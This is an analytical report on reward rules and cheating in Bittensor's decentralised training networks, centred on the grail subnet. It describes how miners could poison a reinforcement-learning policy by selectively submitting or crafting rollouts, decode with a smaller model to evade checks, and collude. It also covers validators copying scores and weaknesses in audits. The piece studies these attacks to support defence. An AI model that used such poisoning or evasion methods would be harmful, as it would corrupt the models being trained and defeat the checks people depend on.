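Templar Research argues that a linear rule would encourage miners to split their work across accounts. But a linear rule is neutral, because two shares of 10 per cent would earn as much as one of 20 per cent. Miners might still split so that a ban would stop only part of their income. The fourth-power rule discourages this, because the two smaller shares would together earn much less than the single larger one.

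It also gives large miners a much larger share of the money than of the work. The table shows an invented network of five miners.

| Share of rollouts | Pay under a linear rule | Pay under grail's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 84.6% |
| 25% | 25% | 12.9% |
| 15% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 12% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 8% | 8% | 0.1% |

How much a miner loses by splitting also depends on the other miners' scores. If the largest miner in this example split into two equal identities, their combined raw score would be an eighth of the original, but their share of the total pay would fall only from 84.6 to 40.7 per cent, because the other miners' scores are so small.

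On the real network, the top miner submitted 7,000 rollouts per window, compared with about 128 for the default software on one A100 GPU, and its score was about 9 million times higher. A volunteer with a single GPU would earn almost nothing competing with such a miner and has little reason to stay. Each departure increases the remaining miners' share of the training data, and with it their influence on the policy. Templar Research intentionally rewarded fast miners so that they would optimise their software. The rule discourages miners from splitting into many small identities, but it also increases the risk of poisoning by a single very large miner.

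The rule also rewards miners for merging. Two miners with 10 per cent each would multiply their combined raw score by eight if they submitted everything under one identity. Their work would then appear to come from a single miner, even if several independent operators had produced it.

The fourth power also raises the reward for cutting corners. A miner who triples its output by decoding with a smaller model multiplies its score by 81 relative to honest miners. That gain is far larger than the saving in computing cost assumed in the ban calculation, so the chance of detection would have to be much higher to deter it.

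The effect on selective submission is the opposite. A miner who deletes half of its rollouts cuts its score to a sixteenth relative to the others. Even deleting a quarter, as the worker in the earlier example did to hide its preference for one style, lowers the score by 68 per cent. A miner who wants only money therefore has a strong reason to submit everything it generates, but someone who wants to steer the policy may accept the lower score.

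This protection could disappear if grail changed what it pays for. Templar Research planned to reward miners for the quality of their rollouts as well as the number. If quality meant correct answers, miners could profit from the selection bias by redrawing until an answer was correct. Templar Research also planned to let the probability check allow a controlled amount of deviation from the current policy, which would make it easier for crafted text to pass.

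### Validators who don't check

Validators on Bittensor also have an incentive to save computation. In the period that Lui and Sun (2025) studied in *Bittensor Protocol*, miners received 41 per cent of new tokens, validators 41 per cent and the subnet's owner 18 per cent. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the chain collected the validators' scores and took a median weighted by each validator's staked tokens. Validators earned more when their scores stayed close to that median.

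A validator can earn money by copying other validators' scores instead of examining any rollouts, a practice called weight copying. This removes independent checks, though it can look harmless because the scores agree. Suppose ten validators each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat in a given window. If they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 97 per cent, but if nine of them copy the tenth, it falls to 30 per cent.

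The same problem can arise outside Bittensor. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) describes a committee whose members could read one another's results on a public chain and submit the same values. To prevent this, each member first commits to its result by submitting a fingerprint made from the result, a random value and the member's own address. Another member can't reuse that fingerprint because it would contain the wrong address.

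A validator can still reuse old scores when the current ones are hidden. On a network where the same miner leads in every window, last hour's scores may be close enough to earn most of the pay. *VeriLLM* goes further by paying a verifier only if the hidden states it committed to pass a spot check, and concludes that a verifier never does better by skipping the work. One party with several verifiers could still do the work once and use it for all of them, so there would still be fewer independent checks than verifiers.

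Lui and Sun mention weight copying but don't measure how common it is. Their study covers 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held a majority of the stake. A group with a majority can determine the median score. On a subnet like grail, where validators' weights decide which miners the trainer trusts, such a group could try to get its own miners' rollouts into training. The study shows that this collusion would be easy to organise, but it doesn't show that it happened.

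The study also compared pay with each wallet's performance score. The correlations varied between subnets, as the ranges show.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Stake and performance score | 0.45–0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance score and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards stake more than quality. The evidence for miners is weaker than it looks, because the performance score measures agreement among validators, who could copy one another's scores, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. Successful miners may also leave their earnings staked, in which case higher rewards would lead to larger stakes as well as the reverse. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI. Their data ends just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures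 may not describe the network today.

### Subnets that game the network

Subnet operators respond to incentives too. Since November 2025, Bittensor has allocated new tokens according to how much people stake in each subnet, minus how much they withdraw. Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, explains that a subnet can improve this figure by destroying the tokens meant for its miners, who often sell what they earn. On 16 April 2026, 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 per cent of their miners' rewards, and only 20 destroyed none. Gaspar owns a firm that analyses Bittensor subnets and discloses that he benefits from interest in the network, but these figures are unflattering to it.

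Miners in an open training run may earn nothing even when it offers token rewards. A ban does little to deter miners who earn nothing, and those who keep contributing anyway may have a motive other than pay.

### Checks on other paid networks

Few other Bittensor subnets publish incident reports as detailed as Templar Research's, but their defences show which kinds of cheating their operators expect. *Bittensor Subnet 47* pays miners to train a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Miners commit to 10,000 rows of data before they know which 320 the validators will audit. If 100 rows are false, a random audit of that size finds at least one about 96 per cent of the time. If only ten are false, the chance drops to 28 per cent, so the audit is less effective against a miner who needs only a few bad examples.

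engy, on subnet 53, sells answers from open models running on consumer GPUs. It currently enforces TOPLOC fingerprints and is introducing an audit that recomputes some of the model's arithmetic. If nothing else checks the tokens, the trick of decoding with a smaller model should work there as it did on grail. Recomputing the arithmetic wouldn't prevent it either, unless the audit also covers how the miner sampled the text.

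Ralph, on subnet 40, used to accept both verified and unverified results. It now counts only runs of its official software on hardware that can prove what it executed. For rollouts, this would stop a miner from editing the text or swapping the model. A miner could perhaps still run the official software several times and submit only the run it preferred, so the network would have to assign the seeds.

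Collusion between miners is harder to prevent, but overlapping assignments can help. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a Bittensor subnet for pre-training in which each pair of miners averages one common piece of the model's weights, and the system compares their results. Two dishonest miners can agree on a false result only for the piece they share. With ten miners, three colluders would control three of the 45 pieces, or 6.7 per cent. An open reinforcement-learning run could likewise give some prompts to two miners. The comparison would need seeded sampling, because two honest miners would otherwise write different answers.

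No public incident report seems to exist for Gensyn's RL Swarm, so it is unknown whether its participants gamed it. Gensyn's researchers and Blagoev studied attacks in their own experiments, not on that network.

### Whether paid reinforcement learning was, and still is, running

When *Hail to the Thief* first appeared in November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralised reinforcement-learning system that paid its participants. It is unclear whether grail was already paying miners. Learn Bittensor's undated directory page, *grail*, lists the ‌system as receiving 1.02 per cent of Bittensor's new tokens but doesn't show when miners began to receive them. The first detailed account of grail, Templar Research's undated post on grail-v0, cites LOGIC, which came out on 5 November 2025, so it probably appeared too late for the paper. Blagoev and colleagues, who altered completions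 to teach a behaviour, therefore seem to have found the weakness independently of grail's miners, who altered them for profit.

Grail lost its operator when Covenant AI left in April 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) claims that community miners restarted subnet 81 from the published code. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026) describes them more cautiously as reviving it. Neither is a technical source or shows that the subnet is training a policy again. Gaspar reports new training on another of Covenant AI's former subnets but doesn't mention any on grail. As of October 2026, no public evidence confirms that grail is updating a model with outside rollouts.

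The dispute also raised the question of who controls miners' pay. Covenant AI's founder accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of cutting off new tokens to its subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied having the ability to do this. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* confirms that a small group called the Triumvirate holds the keys needed to upgrade the chain, and that Steeves aims to decentralise the protocol fully by about December 2027. Until then, a few people can change the system that pays out the tokens, even though a subnet can design its own scoring rule.
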